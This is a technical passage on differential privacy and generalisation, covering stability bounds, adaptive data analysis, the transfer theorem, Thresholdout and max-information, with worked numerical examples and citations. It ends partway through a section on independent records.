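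A single ε can overstate the risk when an algorithm rarely produces its most revealing outputs. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, examined the state-level release of the 2020 US Census, which satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10^(−10). By a standard calculation from these two numbers, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over a blind guess at somebody's attribute. When they instead used the whole curve of false positives against false negatives that the noise permits, the largest possible gain fell to 52 points, which is still large.

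### The sharp bound on total variation

The limit on guessing also determines how far apart two neighbouring output distributions can be in total variation distance. The best rule for telling P from Q with even odds is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. This probability is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and solving for TV gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Randomised response attains this bound, so no smaller function of ε can work for all algorithms. It gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), and the difference between these probabilities is exactly the bound. Pinsker's inequality gives the weaker bound √(ε/2), which at ε = 0.1 is 0.224 instead of 0.050.

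For most pairs of distributions, the total variation distance is below the bound. In the earlier example of the exponential mechanism with two hypotheses, the distance was 0.23. The larger of the two max-divergences was 0.62, which gives a bound of 0.30.

Mukherjee and Lokam use the same bound to study an attacker who can have the algorithm rerun k times on the same data. If D is the largest distance between two possible records, his expected squared error on the hardest target is at least

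(D²/8) · (2/(e^ε + 1))^k.

At ε = 1, each further run multiplies this floor by 0.54, so the protection shrinks quickly, as expected when the ε values of repeated runs add up.

### How much one record can change the loss

Let ℓ(h, x) be the loss of hypothesis h on example x, with values between 0 and 1. For classification, the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm has uniform stability γ if replacing one training record changes its expected loss on any example by at most γ. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, describe differential privacy as a form of uniform stability for randomised algorithms.

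The loss is nonnegative, so by the earlier rule for averages its average under P, written E_P, is at most e^ε times its average under Q, written E_Q. Hence

E_P[ℓ(h, x)] − E_Q[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ (e^ε − 1) · E_Q[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ e^ε − 1.

The same argument with P and Q exchanged covers the other direction, so the algorithm has uniform stability e^ε − 1. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this connection folklore in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and Rakhlin (2018) presents it in textbook form in *Information-Theoretic Notions of Stability. Differential Privacy*.

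The last step is wasteful, because it replaces an average loss by 1. Total variation gives a better result. The difference between the two averages is the sum of (p − q)·ℓ over all hypotheses. It is largest when ℓ is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere, and the sum is then the total variation distance. The algorithm therefore has uniform stability

γ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | Limit on guessing between two records | e^ε − 1 | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
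|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.649 | 0.245 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.718 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 6.389 | 0.762 |

For small ε, the sharper value is about half of e^ε − 1. Two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the bound e^ε − 1 is trivial once ε reaches ln 2. The sharper value stays below 1 for every finite ε, although it is already 0.987 at ε = 5.

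The intermediate inequality E_P[ℓ] ≤ e^ε·E_Q[ℓ] remains useful when losses are small. If ε = 1 and the expected loss on an example is 0.02 under Q, the expected loss under P is at most about 0.054. Adding the total variation bound of 0.462 to 0.02 gives a much weaker limit of 0.482.

The hospital could keep the hypothesis h on its own server instead of publishing it, and return only a noisy diagnosis for each patient somebody asks about. Feldman and Vondrak note that if each such prediction is ε-differentially private, its expected loss at any example still has uniform stability e^ε − 1, because the argument depends only on the distribution of the prediction at that example.

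These limits hold for every ε-differentially private algorithm, so a particular algorithm may be much more stable than they require. Its stability may also fall as noise is added. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) analysed training spread over many participants, some of whom may send arbitrary messages to disrupt it. The others add Gaussian noise to what they send, and the server uses an averaging rule designed to resist disruption. When the noise is weak, adding more makes the algorithm less stable in the worst case, because the noise interferes with the averaging rule. Stability improves again once the noise is strong. This is compatible with the general bound, which only limits how unstable an algorithm can be.

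### The expected generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a hypothesis's loss on the population and its loss on the training sample. It arises because the algorithm may have fitted accidental features of the training records. Uniform stability limits the expected gap, which can be proved by swapping a training record for a fresh one.

Let the records z₁, …, zₙ of S and one more record z be independent draws from the population. Let Sᵢ be the dataset S with zᵢ replaced by z. The expected population loss is E[ℓ(A(S), z)], because z was not used in training. The expected training loss is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)].

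The records zᵢ and z come independently from the same population, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. After the exchange, S becomes Sᵢ and

E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(Sᵢ), z)].

On the left the algorithm has trained on the record that tests it. On the right it has trained on zᵢ's replacement z, and z is also the test record, so the situation is the same. The expected gap is therefore the average over i of

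E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sᵢ), z)].

Both terms now use the same test record, and the training sets S and Sᵢ are neighbours. Uniform stability limits each difference to γ in absolute value, so

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 0.1, the expected error on new patients is within 5 percentage points of the expected error on the training patients. Dwork and colleagues state the result with e^ε − 1 on the right-hand side of the inequality. The multiplicative inequality in the same proof shows that the expected population loss is at most e^ε times the expected training loss. If the expected training error is 2% and ε = 1, the expected population error is at most about 5.4%.

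The bound does not depend on the dataset size n, and for some algorithms the gap between training and population error stays the same as n grows. Suppose each record is a person from an enormous population together with a label decided by a fair coin, so there is nothing to learn. The exponential mechanism chooses among all possible labellings of the population, giving each the weight exp(−ε·errors/2). At ε = 1 the chosen labelling agrees with each training record with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.622, and with a new person's label with probability 1/2. The training error is therefore about 0.378 and the population error is 0.5. The gap of 0.122, roughly a quarter of the limit of 0.462, is the same for a hundred records as for a million, as long as the population is far larger than the sample.

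Other algorithms become more stable with more data. Feldman and Vondrak give the example of minimising a suitable convex loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² on the parameters w, which has uniform stability 1/(λn). The limit from differential privacy alone shrinks in this way only if ε decreases as n increases.

An algorithm can have a small gap without learning anything. One that ignores its data and always returns the rule that labels every patient "healthy" satisfies the definition of differential privacy at ε = 0. It is perfectly stable and its expected gap is zero, but it misses every sick patient in both the sample and the population. A useful learner also needs a small training loss, which differential privacy does not guarantee.

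### Facts about the population

In the 1970s the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. The limit on posterior odds resembles this goal, but it assumes that the observer already knows the other records. Without that assumption, no useful study can achieve the goal.

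*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a health insurer that doesn't yet know how smoking relates to lung disease. A clinical study finds a strong link, and the insurer raises its premiums for smokers. Alice, a smoker, now pays more, and the insurer has learned something about her health, whether or not she took part in the study.

The bound for groups of records explains why differential privacy permits this. Suppose 100 of the study's records would have looked different if smoking were harmless. The probability of the published result can then differ between the two possibilities by a factor of up to e^(100ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 0.1. The insurer can go from complete uncertainty to near certainty about smoking, even though changing any single record alters the probability of the result by at most 10.5%. A definition that prevented this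 would also prevent the study from finding anything out. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, an article on differentialprivacy.org, argues that treating such conclusions as breaches would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare what the insurer concludes when the algorithm runs on the real data with what it concludes when a default value replaces Alice's record. Replacing her record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε under each of the insurer's competing theories. The odds between two theories therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε) between the two cases, whatever the insurer believed beforehand. If the study with Alice's record leaves the insurer 95% sure that smoking is harmful, then at ε = 0.1 the same result without her record would leave it between 94.0% and 95.9% sure.

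Kasiviswanathan and Smith state that the two sets of conclusions differ by at most e^ε − 1 in total variation. Their written proof gives this bound only for algorithms with parameter ε/2, but the stated bound is correct. By the formula for absolute changes given earlier, a factor of e^(2ε) in the odds can change a probability by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is less than e^ε − 1.

### Records that depend on each other

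The insurer learned about Alice through a general fact, but an observer can also learn about her through particular people, such as her relatives. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) gives the example of a woman, Athena, whose identical twin is in the same database and always has the same value. If Athena's value were different, her twin's would be too, so the two possible datasets differ in two records and the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 0.5, an observer with an even prior could become 73% sure of her value, compared with 62% if she had no twin. With n identical clones, the factor is e^(nε).

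When the observer doesn't know the other records, the probability of h given Athena's value is an average over what those records might be. If they are independent of hers, the average has the same weights for either value, and a term-by-term comparison shows that changing her value changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. If they depend on hers, changing her value also changes the weights, so the probability can change by a larger factor.

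If the dependence between records is weak enough, it weakens the privacy guarantee by a limited amount. Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how strongly each record influences each of the others and add up the influences for each person. If every total is at most 1 − c, for some c between 0 and 1, the odds about any one person change by a factor of at most e^(2ε/c). With c = 1/2, this is e^(4ε). As the totals approach 1, the exponent can become arbitrarily large compared with ε. For positively related records, the worst case occurs with one of the most common private algorithms, which adds Laplace noise to a sum.

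Some researchers concluded that differential privacy tacitly assumes independent records. Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* presents this as a weakness and introduces a variant called dependent differential privacy. Kazan and colleagues observe that it may be unreasonable to assume independence in data about a contagious disease.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reply that the definition requires no assumptions about the population, and that the critics have confused association with causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the result through both her record and Byron's, so the result may reveal more about her genes than ε suggests. Changing only the record Ada submits leaves Byron's unchanged, so the probability of any result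 changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two records are related. Tschantz, Sen and Datta connect this to a distinction between secrets about you and secrets from you, made by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. The definition protects secrets from you.

The reply is mathematically correct and fits Ada's decision. She can withhold her own record but not her son's, and ε limits the difference her choice makes. The critics are right that Ada may care more about whether the survey exposes her disease than about whose record exposed it, and she cannot tell from ε alone whether it will. The survey's organisers can limit what a family's records reveal together by using the bound for groups to choose a smaller ε, though this requires more noise.

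## How does stability to one record prevent overfitting with high probability?

The bound on the expected generalisation gap limits only an average over all samples and all runs of the algorithm. A hospital that trains one diagnostic rule on one sample needs a guarantee that holds for that run with high probability. If the rule looks 20 percentage points too accurate on its sample in half of all runs and 20 points too inaccurate in the other half, the expected gap is zero although every run is misleading. The hospital may also ask many questions of the same records and need all the answers to be right at once. Differential privacy provides both kinds of guarantee, even when somebody chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

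### How adaptive questions overfit

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate population averages, such as the share of patients with a certain marker or the error rate of a rule. Each question is a function φ that gives every record a number between 0 and 1. The true answer φ* is the average over the population, and the estimate φ(S) is the average over the n sampled records. If the analyst fixes a question before drawing the sample, φ(S) misses φ* by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For k questions fixed in advance, the probability that at least one estimate misses by more than τ is at most 2ke^(−2nτ²), so a sample of order ln(k)/τ² is enough. At τ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, a thousand questions need about 2,100 records and a million need about 3,500.

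This calculation fails when the questions depend on earlier answers. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes records with k − 1 yes/no features and a yes/no label, all of them independent coin flips. The analyst first asks how often each feature agrees with the label. She keeps the features that agreed more than half the time and finally asks how accurately a majority vote among them predicts the label. On the population, the vote is right 50% of the time, like any other rule.

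Suppose n and k are both 10,000. About 5,000 features pass, and each agrees with the label on about 50.4% of the sample by chance. On a sampled record, the correct label leads by 40 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 71 votes, so the majority is right on about 71% of the sample. With k = 1,000, it is right on about 57%. (Smith's figures for these two cases, 67% and 55%, are slightly lower.) Nearly all the earlier answers were accurate to within about two percentage points, and only the answer to the question that combined them was badly wrong.

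The error of this attack grows like √(k/n), so an analyst can construct a question whose sample average is wrong by τ after seeing a number of averages proportional to τ²n (about 20τ²n for the majority vote). Raw averages are therefore accurate to within τ on k adaptive questions only if n is at least of order k/τ². Splitting the sample into k parts and using a fresh part for each question is safe, but it also needs at least k/τ² records.

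An analyst can overfit with just two questions if a question can give records any value between 0 and 1. Smith describes a first question whose sample average encodes the whole sample in its low-order digits. The analyst decodes them and asks a second question that is 1 on the sampled records and 0 on all others. Its sample average is 1, but its population average is close to 0 if the population is large and varied. This overfitting depends on what the first answer reveals about the sample, which a privacy definition limits.

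### The transfer theorem

Dwork and colleagues made this connection in their first paper on adaptive analysis. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues then gave a simpler proof with better bounds in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). They call approximate differential privacy "max-KL stability" to place it among the stability notions of learning theory, and they stress that it is useful even when the data are not about people.

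In their setting, an algorithm holds the sample and answers k questions from an analyst, who may use any strategy. The output is the whole transcript of questions and answers. For questions about averages, the theorem has two conditions:

- **Accuracy on the sample.** For every dataset, all k answers lie within τ/8 of the sample averages with probability at least 1 − τβ/16.
- **Stability.** For every analyst, the transcript satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = τ/64 and δ = τβ/32.

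If the n records are independent draws from any population, all k answers lie within τ of the population averages with probability at least 1 − β.

A designer can check both conditions without knowing anything about the population, because neither involves it. The noise that makes the answers stable also makes them less accurate. A larger sample makes both conditions easier to satisfy, because its averages need less noise to be equally stable.

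For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the theorem requires ε to be as small as 0.0016 and δ as small as 0.00016. The first paper by Dwork and colleagues required a much smaller δ, of order (β/k)^(1/τ), which is about 10^(−43) for k = 1000 questions.

### The monitor argument

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose both conditions hold but, for some analyst and population, at least one answer is wrong by more than τ with probability above β. Bassily and colleagues construct an imaginary procedure, the monitor, that turns this small chance into a likely event.

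The monitor takes T independent samples of n records each, where T is 1/β rounded down, and runs the complete interaction between algorithm and analyst on each sample. At β = 0.05 there are 20 runs. It then selects, from all kT questions, the one whose answer is furthest from the true population average, and outputs that question φ and the index t of its run. The monitor can use the true averages, which a real analyst wouldn't know, because it exists only in the proof.

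With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)^T, at least one of the T runs contains an answer wrong by more than τ. This bound is at least 1/2, and it is 64% for 20 runs. The selected answer therefore has an expected error of at least τ/2 on the population. By the accuracy condition, the same answer is close to the average on its own sample Sₜ. Subtracting τ/4 for inaccuracy on the sample leaves an expected difference of at least τ/4 between φ(Sₜ) and φ*. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, because the monitor outputs 1 − φ instead of φ whenever the answer errs in the other direction.

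The monitor is also stable. Replacing one of the nT records affects only one run, whose transcript satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The selection uses only the transcripts and the population averages, so it is post-processing. The pair (φ, t) therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with the same ε and δ, however many runs there are.

Stability limits the expected difference between sample and population. The earlier argument that swaps a training record for a fresh one extends to T samples and gives

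|E[φ* − φ(Sₜ)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + Tδ.

For the ε and δ in the theorem, the right-hand side is below τ/8, but the monitor was supposed to achieve at least τ/4. This contradiction proves that the algorithm fails with probability at most β. The number of questions k does not appear in the bound, because the monitor can search through any number of them without using the records again.

A learning algorithm that publishes a single hypothesis needs no accuracy condition. Bassily and colleagues use a similar monitor to show that, if the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the generalisation gap reaches 18ε with probability below δ/ε. The result holds for ε below 1/3, δ below ε/4 and n at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε². The constants are much better under pure differential privacy. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues use a bound showing that the gap reaches τ with probability at most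 6e^(−τ²n) if ε is at most τ. With 10,000 records and ε = τ = 0.05, that probability is less than one in ten billion.

### Where total variation and KL stability fall short

Bassily and colleagues also define stability using the other two distances. The table gives the condition on the output distributions P and Q from neighbouring datasets and the approximate level of stability after k adaptive questions.

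| Notion | Condition for one question | After k questions | Guarantee for the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation stability | TV(P, Q) ≤ γ | kγ | Small error on average |
| KL stability | D₁(P‖Q) ≤ 2γ² | √k · γ | Small error on average |
| Max-KL stability | D∞^δ(P‖Q) ≤ ε | √k · ε and k · δ | Small error with high probability |

Processing the output preserves pure differential privacy, KL stability and total variation stability. Pure ε-differential privacy with ε at most 1 implies KL stability with γ = ε, which implies total variation stability with the same γ by Pinsker's inequality.

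The proof needs the stronger notion when it adds up the contributions of the T samples. The expected value of φ(Sₜ) is a sum of T terms, one for each run that the monitor might select. Replacing a record multiplies each term by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. Because the selection probabilities sum to 1, the factor e^ε increases the sum by at most e^ε − 1, regardless of T. Under total variation stability, each term can change by an additive γ, even if the monitor selects that run with a probability of only 1/T. These changes can add up to Tγ, so a failure probability of one in a million would require a γ a million times smaller.

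Under max-KL stability, only δ has to shrink with T. This is a large advantage because the noise an algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/ε but only as a power of log(1/δ).

An algorithm that publishes the whole sample with probability 0.01 and otherwise publishes nothing has total variation stability 0.01. Yet it lets an analyst overfit completely in one run out of a hundred, whatever the sample size. Total variation stability controls only the average error, which is small here. If the expected largest error is τ, Markov's inequality allows an error of 10τ in a tenth of all runs. Bassily and colleagues describe the guarantees from max-KL stability as having tails that shrink exponentially, and those from the two weaker notions as having tails that shrink polynomially.

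### How many records k questions need

The simplest stable algorithm adds independent noise to every answer. Suppose each answer satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε₀. By the composition rule for approximate differential privacy, k answers together have a parameter of about ε₀√k. The transfer theorem requires a total of order τ, so ε₀ must be about τ/√k. The noise on each average is then about 1/(nε₀) = √k/(nτ). This is at most τ when

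n ≥ √k/τ².

Under pure differential privacy, the parameters add up to kε₀. The same calculation then gives k/τ², which is no better than the bound for raw averages. The gain from adding independent noise therefore requires a positive δ.

| Method | Sample size, without constants and most logarithms | For τ = 0.1 and k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages, questions fixed in advance | ln(k)/τ² | 920 |
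| Raw averages, adaptive questions | k/τ² | 1,000,000 |
| Noisy averages, first analysis by Dwork and colleagues | √k/τ^2.5 | 31,600 |
| Noisy averages, analysis by Bassily and colleagues | √k/τ² | 10,000 |

*A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) later removed logarithmic factors from the last bound by using noise that never exceeds a fixed size.

Bassily and colleagues prove that their link between stability and overfitting is optimal up to constants. They divide a sample into blocks of τn records and publish each block with probability δ. This algorithm is (0, δ)-differentially private. With probability at least δ/(2τ), it publishes at least one block, and the analyst can ask what share of records appears in the published blocks. This share is at least τ on the sample but zero on a continuous population. A better analysis therefore could not lower the bound on the failure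 probability by more than a constant factor. They also note that no differentially private method can answer k such questions with substantially fewer than √k/τ² records.

Methods that don't rely on differential privacy might do better. Smith reports a lower bound of order √k/τ for every method when the set of possible records is large enough, so growth with √k is unavoidable, but it leaves a gap in the dependence on τ. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) proves that √k/τ² is essentially optimal for any method with post hoc generalisation, which means that nobody who sees the answers can find a question on which the sample and population disagree. The best known methods all have this property. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) extends lower bounds to methods that are accurate on the population but not necessarily on the sample.

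These lower bounds concern the hardest sequences of questions. In the majority-vote example, the analyst adapts only once, after the first k − 1 answers. For questions asked in r rounds, Dwork and colleagues give a method that needs about r·ln(k)/τ² records, even if it isn't given the boundaries between rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) explains that the best method depends largely on the number of rounds. Gaussian noise suits an analysis with many rounds, while splitting the data or using a reusable holdout can give a lower error when there are few.

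### A reusable holdout

Adding noise to every answer is inconvenient for an analyst who wants to explore the data freely. Machine learning practitioners usually split data into a training set for fitting a rule and a holdout set for testing it. The test is valid once, but using its result to improve the rule makes the next test adaptive. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that protects only the holdout set and gives the analyst unrestricted access to the training set.

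For each question φ, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns nothing about the holdout set except that the two averages roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise and deducts one unit from a budget B. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

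With noise of scale σ, the procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 2B/(σn), where B is the number of times the analyst overfits. ε does not depend on the number of questions. If the analysis allows a positive δ, the holdout size required for m questions grows roughly as √B · ln(m)/τ². The number of questions can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

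Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which no attribute was related to the label. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 normally distributed attributes and a label decided by a fair coin. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in magnitude on each. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500, pass this test by chance. From these the analyst took the k with the largest training correlations and built a classifier by adding them up, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

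At k = 500, the ordinary holdout set gave an accuracy of over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same records to choose the attributes and to test the result. With Thresholdout, the holdout set showed essentially no overfitting, and the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the truth, consistent with the chosen threshold of the same size.

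In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, so the best possible accuracy was about 61%. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection didn't hide the real pattern. Both experiments used Gaussian noise and a smaller threshold than the proof requires. They support the method in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the exact version tested.

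### Typical data instead of the worst case

Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide the most unusual record in the most unusual dataset. This makes sense for privacy, because unusual people deserve protection too, but overfitting matters only for the data and questions that actually occur. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, make this objection and add that the guarantees from differential privacy are better than those from simple data splitting only when the dataset is very large. Requiring worst-case stability can also rule out useful methods. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) cites a 2011 proof that no algorithm constrained to produce sparse rules, which use only a few variables, can be stable in this sense. Average-case stability, which limits the effect of a randomly chosen record, is a weaker alternative.

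Shenfeld and Ligett start from an exact formula for the harm that adaptivity does. Let v be the answers so far, and let K(x) be the probability of a record x given v, divided by its original probability. If the answers disclose nothing about the sample, K is 1 everywhere. The average of a new question φ under the updated distribution is the original average of K·φ, and K has an average of 1, so

(average of φ given v) − φ* = Cov(φ, K).

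Pure ε-differential privacy keeps K between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every record, which bounds the covariance for every possible question. But the covariance can be small even when K is sometimes large. For example, if earlier answers disclosed the entire sample but the next question did not depend on them, there would be no overfitting.

This formula leads to a stability condition that depends on the questions actually asked. With Laplace or Gaussian noise, the required sample size then scales with the variance of the questions, whereas in the differential privacy analysis it scales with the square of their range. For a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, the range is 1 but the variance is about 0.0001. The improvement requires a known upper limit on the variance, and it disappears for questions with answers near one half, such as the accuracy of a weak classifier.

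Public machine learning benchmarks offer a test of how much typical behaviour differs from the worst case, because developers have tuned models on the same test sets for years without adding noise. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle competitions, where a final evaluation on fresh data frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set. The evidence of overfitting is weaker in image recognition. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on a new test set for the CIFAR-10 benchmark and by 11% to 14% on one for ImageNet, but mainly because the new images came from a slightly different distribution. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones, which would be surprising if developers had merely fitted the old images.

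One explanation is that developers use very little of the information in a test score. Suppose a benchmark only accepts or rejects each proposed improvement, and testing stops after 100 proposals or five acceptances. The next proposal can depend only on the decisions so far, so about 79 million different proposals could arise across all possible histories of decisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,400 test records are enough to estimate all their scores to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with about 740 for a single proposal fixed in advance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this kind of counting to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the result on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether each change passed and divides the permitted error probability among all possible histories.

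More detailed feedback weakens this protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and report the best result so far under every weighting of them. The extra test data needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until the required test set is again of order √k. With many criteria, this extra data is needed even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately the best. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed that such feedback can be exploited, but they do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

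## How much can the hypothesis reveal about the whole training set?

An ε-differentially private algorithm trained on n records can reveal at most nε nats of information about its training set. A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. If the records are independent and we ignore events of small probability β, the limit falls to about nε²/8 plus a term that grows with √n. If an algorithm reveals at most k nats, a bad event such as severe overfitting is at most e^k times as likely as it would be for a hypothesis chosen without looking at the data.

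### Max-information

Let S be a random dataset and Y the hypothesis that the algorithm produces from it. If we ran the algorithm on a separate dataset from the same source, the resulting hypothesis would have the same distribution as Y but would be independent of S. Write S × Y for such an independent pair. The max-information is the max-divergence between the real pair and the independent one:

I∞(S; Y) = D∞((S, Y)‖S × Y).

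Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information, I∞, in their paper on holdout reuse. The largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outcomes, so e^(I∞) is the largest value of P(y | s)/P(y), where s is the training set and y is the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, it is also the largest value of P(s | y)/P(s). If the max-information is k, seeing the hypothesis can multiply the probability of any particular training set by at most e^k.

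The β-approximate max-information, I∞^β(S; Y), uses the β-approximate max-divergence instead. A value of at most k means that, for every event O about the pair,

P[(S, Y) ∈ O] ≤ e^k · P[S × Y ∈ O] + β.

To prove such a bound, it is enough to show that the log-ratio ln(P(y | s)/P(y)) exceeds k with probability at most β.

Max-information depends on the distribution of the data. Suppose one person answers a yes/no question by randomised response, reporting the truth with probability 3/4. If half the population would truthfully say "yes", each report has probability 1/2 overall, so the largest ratio is 0.75/0.5 and the max-information is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If only 1% would say "yes", a reported "yes" has probability 0.255 overall, and the max-information rises to ln(0.75/0.255) ≈ 1.08. As true "yes" answers become rarer, it approaches the algorithm's ε, ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

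### The lemma and the linear bound

The max-information of an algorithm, I∞(A, n), is the upper limit of I∞(S; A(S)) over all distributions of datasets of size n. Dwork and colleagues prove that

I∞(A, n) = max over all S and S' of D∞(A(S)‖A(S')),

where S and S' may differ in any number of records.

Let k be the right-hand side. For any distribution over datasets, P(y) is an average of P(y | s') over the possible datasets s', so at least one of them has P(y | s') ≤ P(y). Therefore

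P(y | s) ≤ e^k · P(y | s') ≤ e^k · P(y)

for every s and y, and the max-information is at most k.

For the converse, suppose the algorithm has max-information k, and take any two datasets s and s'. Let the source produce s with a small probability w and s' otherwise. Then

P(y | s) ≤ e^k · [w · P(y | s) + (1 − w) · P(y | s')].

Letting w go to zero gives P(y | s) ≤ e^k · P(y | s'), so D∞(A(s)‖A(s')) ≤ k. The survey example used the same argument, with the true "yes" as the rare dataset.

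Differential privacy limits the divergence between neighbours, and the bound for groups of records extends this to nε for datasets that differ in all n records. The lemma turns this directly into

I∞(A, n) ≤ nε.

The linear bound needs no β and holds however the records depend on each other. Randomised response attains it, since its outputs on the all-yes and all-no datasets have a max-divergence of exactly nε.

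### Multiplying the probability of a bad event

Call a pair (s, y) bad if hypothesis y overfits dataset s, for example because its training error is at least τ below its population error. Suppose that, for every fixed hypothesis, a random dataset makes the pair bad with probability at most q. If the algorithm has β-approximate max-information k, then

P[(S, Y) is bad] ≤ e^k · q + β.

For n independent records and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives q = e^(−2nτ²). The guarantee is therefore useful when k is well below 2nτ². With the linear bound, this means ε < 2τ², or ε < 0.005 for τ = 0.05.

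Mutual information is the KL divergence between the same two distributions, so it is the average of the log-ratio. It never exceeds the max-information, but it can be small even when the log-ratio is large on rare outcomes. Suppose there are e^50 equally likely datasets, and an algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. Its mutual information is 0.02 × 50 = 1 nat. Let the bad event be that the published dataset is exactly the one used for training. Any fixed output has probability at most e^(−50) of matching a random dataset, yet the bad event happens in 2% of runs. If the max-information were 1 nat, this probability would be at most e^(−49), but the max-information is actually 50 nats.

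In general, a mutual information of I guarantees only

P[(S, Y) is bad] ≤ (I + ln 2)/ln(1/q).

Halving this limit requires squaring q, which for overfitting means doubling the number of records. With max-information, the same doubling squares the factor e^(−2nτ²). Dwork and colleagues point out that a tighter proof would not remove this weakness of mutual information.

### Combining private steps with short outputs

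If one algorithm has β₁-approximate max-information at most k₁, and a second has β₂-approximate max-information at most k₂ whatever output it receives from the first, then the two together have (β₁ + β₂)-approximate max-information at most k₁ + k₂. Both bounds must hold for every distribution over datasets, because the first output changes what we know about the data and the second algorithm's bound must hold for the updated distribution. Processing an output cannot increase its max-information, just as it cannot weaken differential privacy.

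An algorithm with few possible outputs also has limited max-information, even if it is deterministic and so fails differential privacy for every finite ε. Suppose it has m possible outputs. If P(y | s)/P(y) is at least m/β for some s, then P(y) is at most β/m, because no probability exceeds 1. The total probability of such outputs is at most β, so the approximate max-information is at most ln(m/β).

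Dwork and colleagues use short outputs in SparseValidate, a companion to Thresholdout. It reports whether a result passes a check on the holdout set. The analyst may choose any yes/no function of the holdout set as the check, even one whose answer can flip when a single record changes. If nearly all checks pass, a few numbers can describe the whole list of results.

The addition rule covers analyses that mix both kinds of step. Suppose an analyst first gets 20 yes/no answers about 10,000 records and then runs a private algorithm with ε = 0.001. The answers have about a million possible combinations, which gives 18.5 nats at β = 0.01. The private step adds at most 10 nats. The total of 28.5 is well below 50, the value of 2nτ² for τ = 0.05. The probability that the final hypothesis overfits by 0.05 is therefore at most slightly above 1%.

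### Why independent records reveal much less

The linear bound assumes that every record contributes its full ε in the same direction. With independent records this almost never happens, because some records look more likely given the hypothesis and others less likely.

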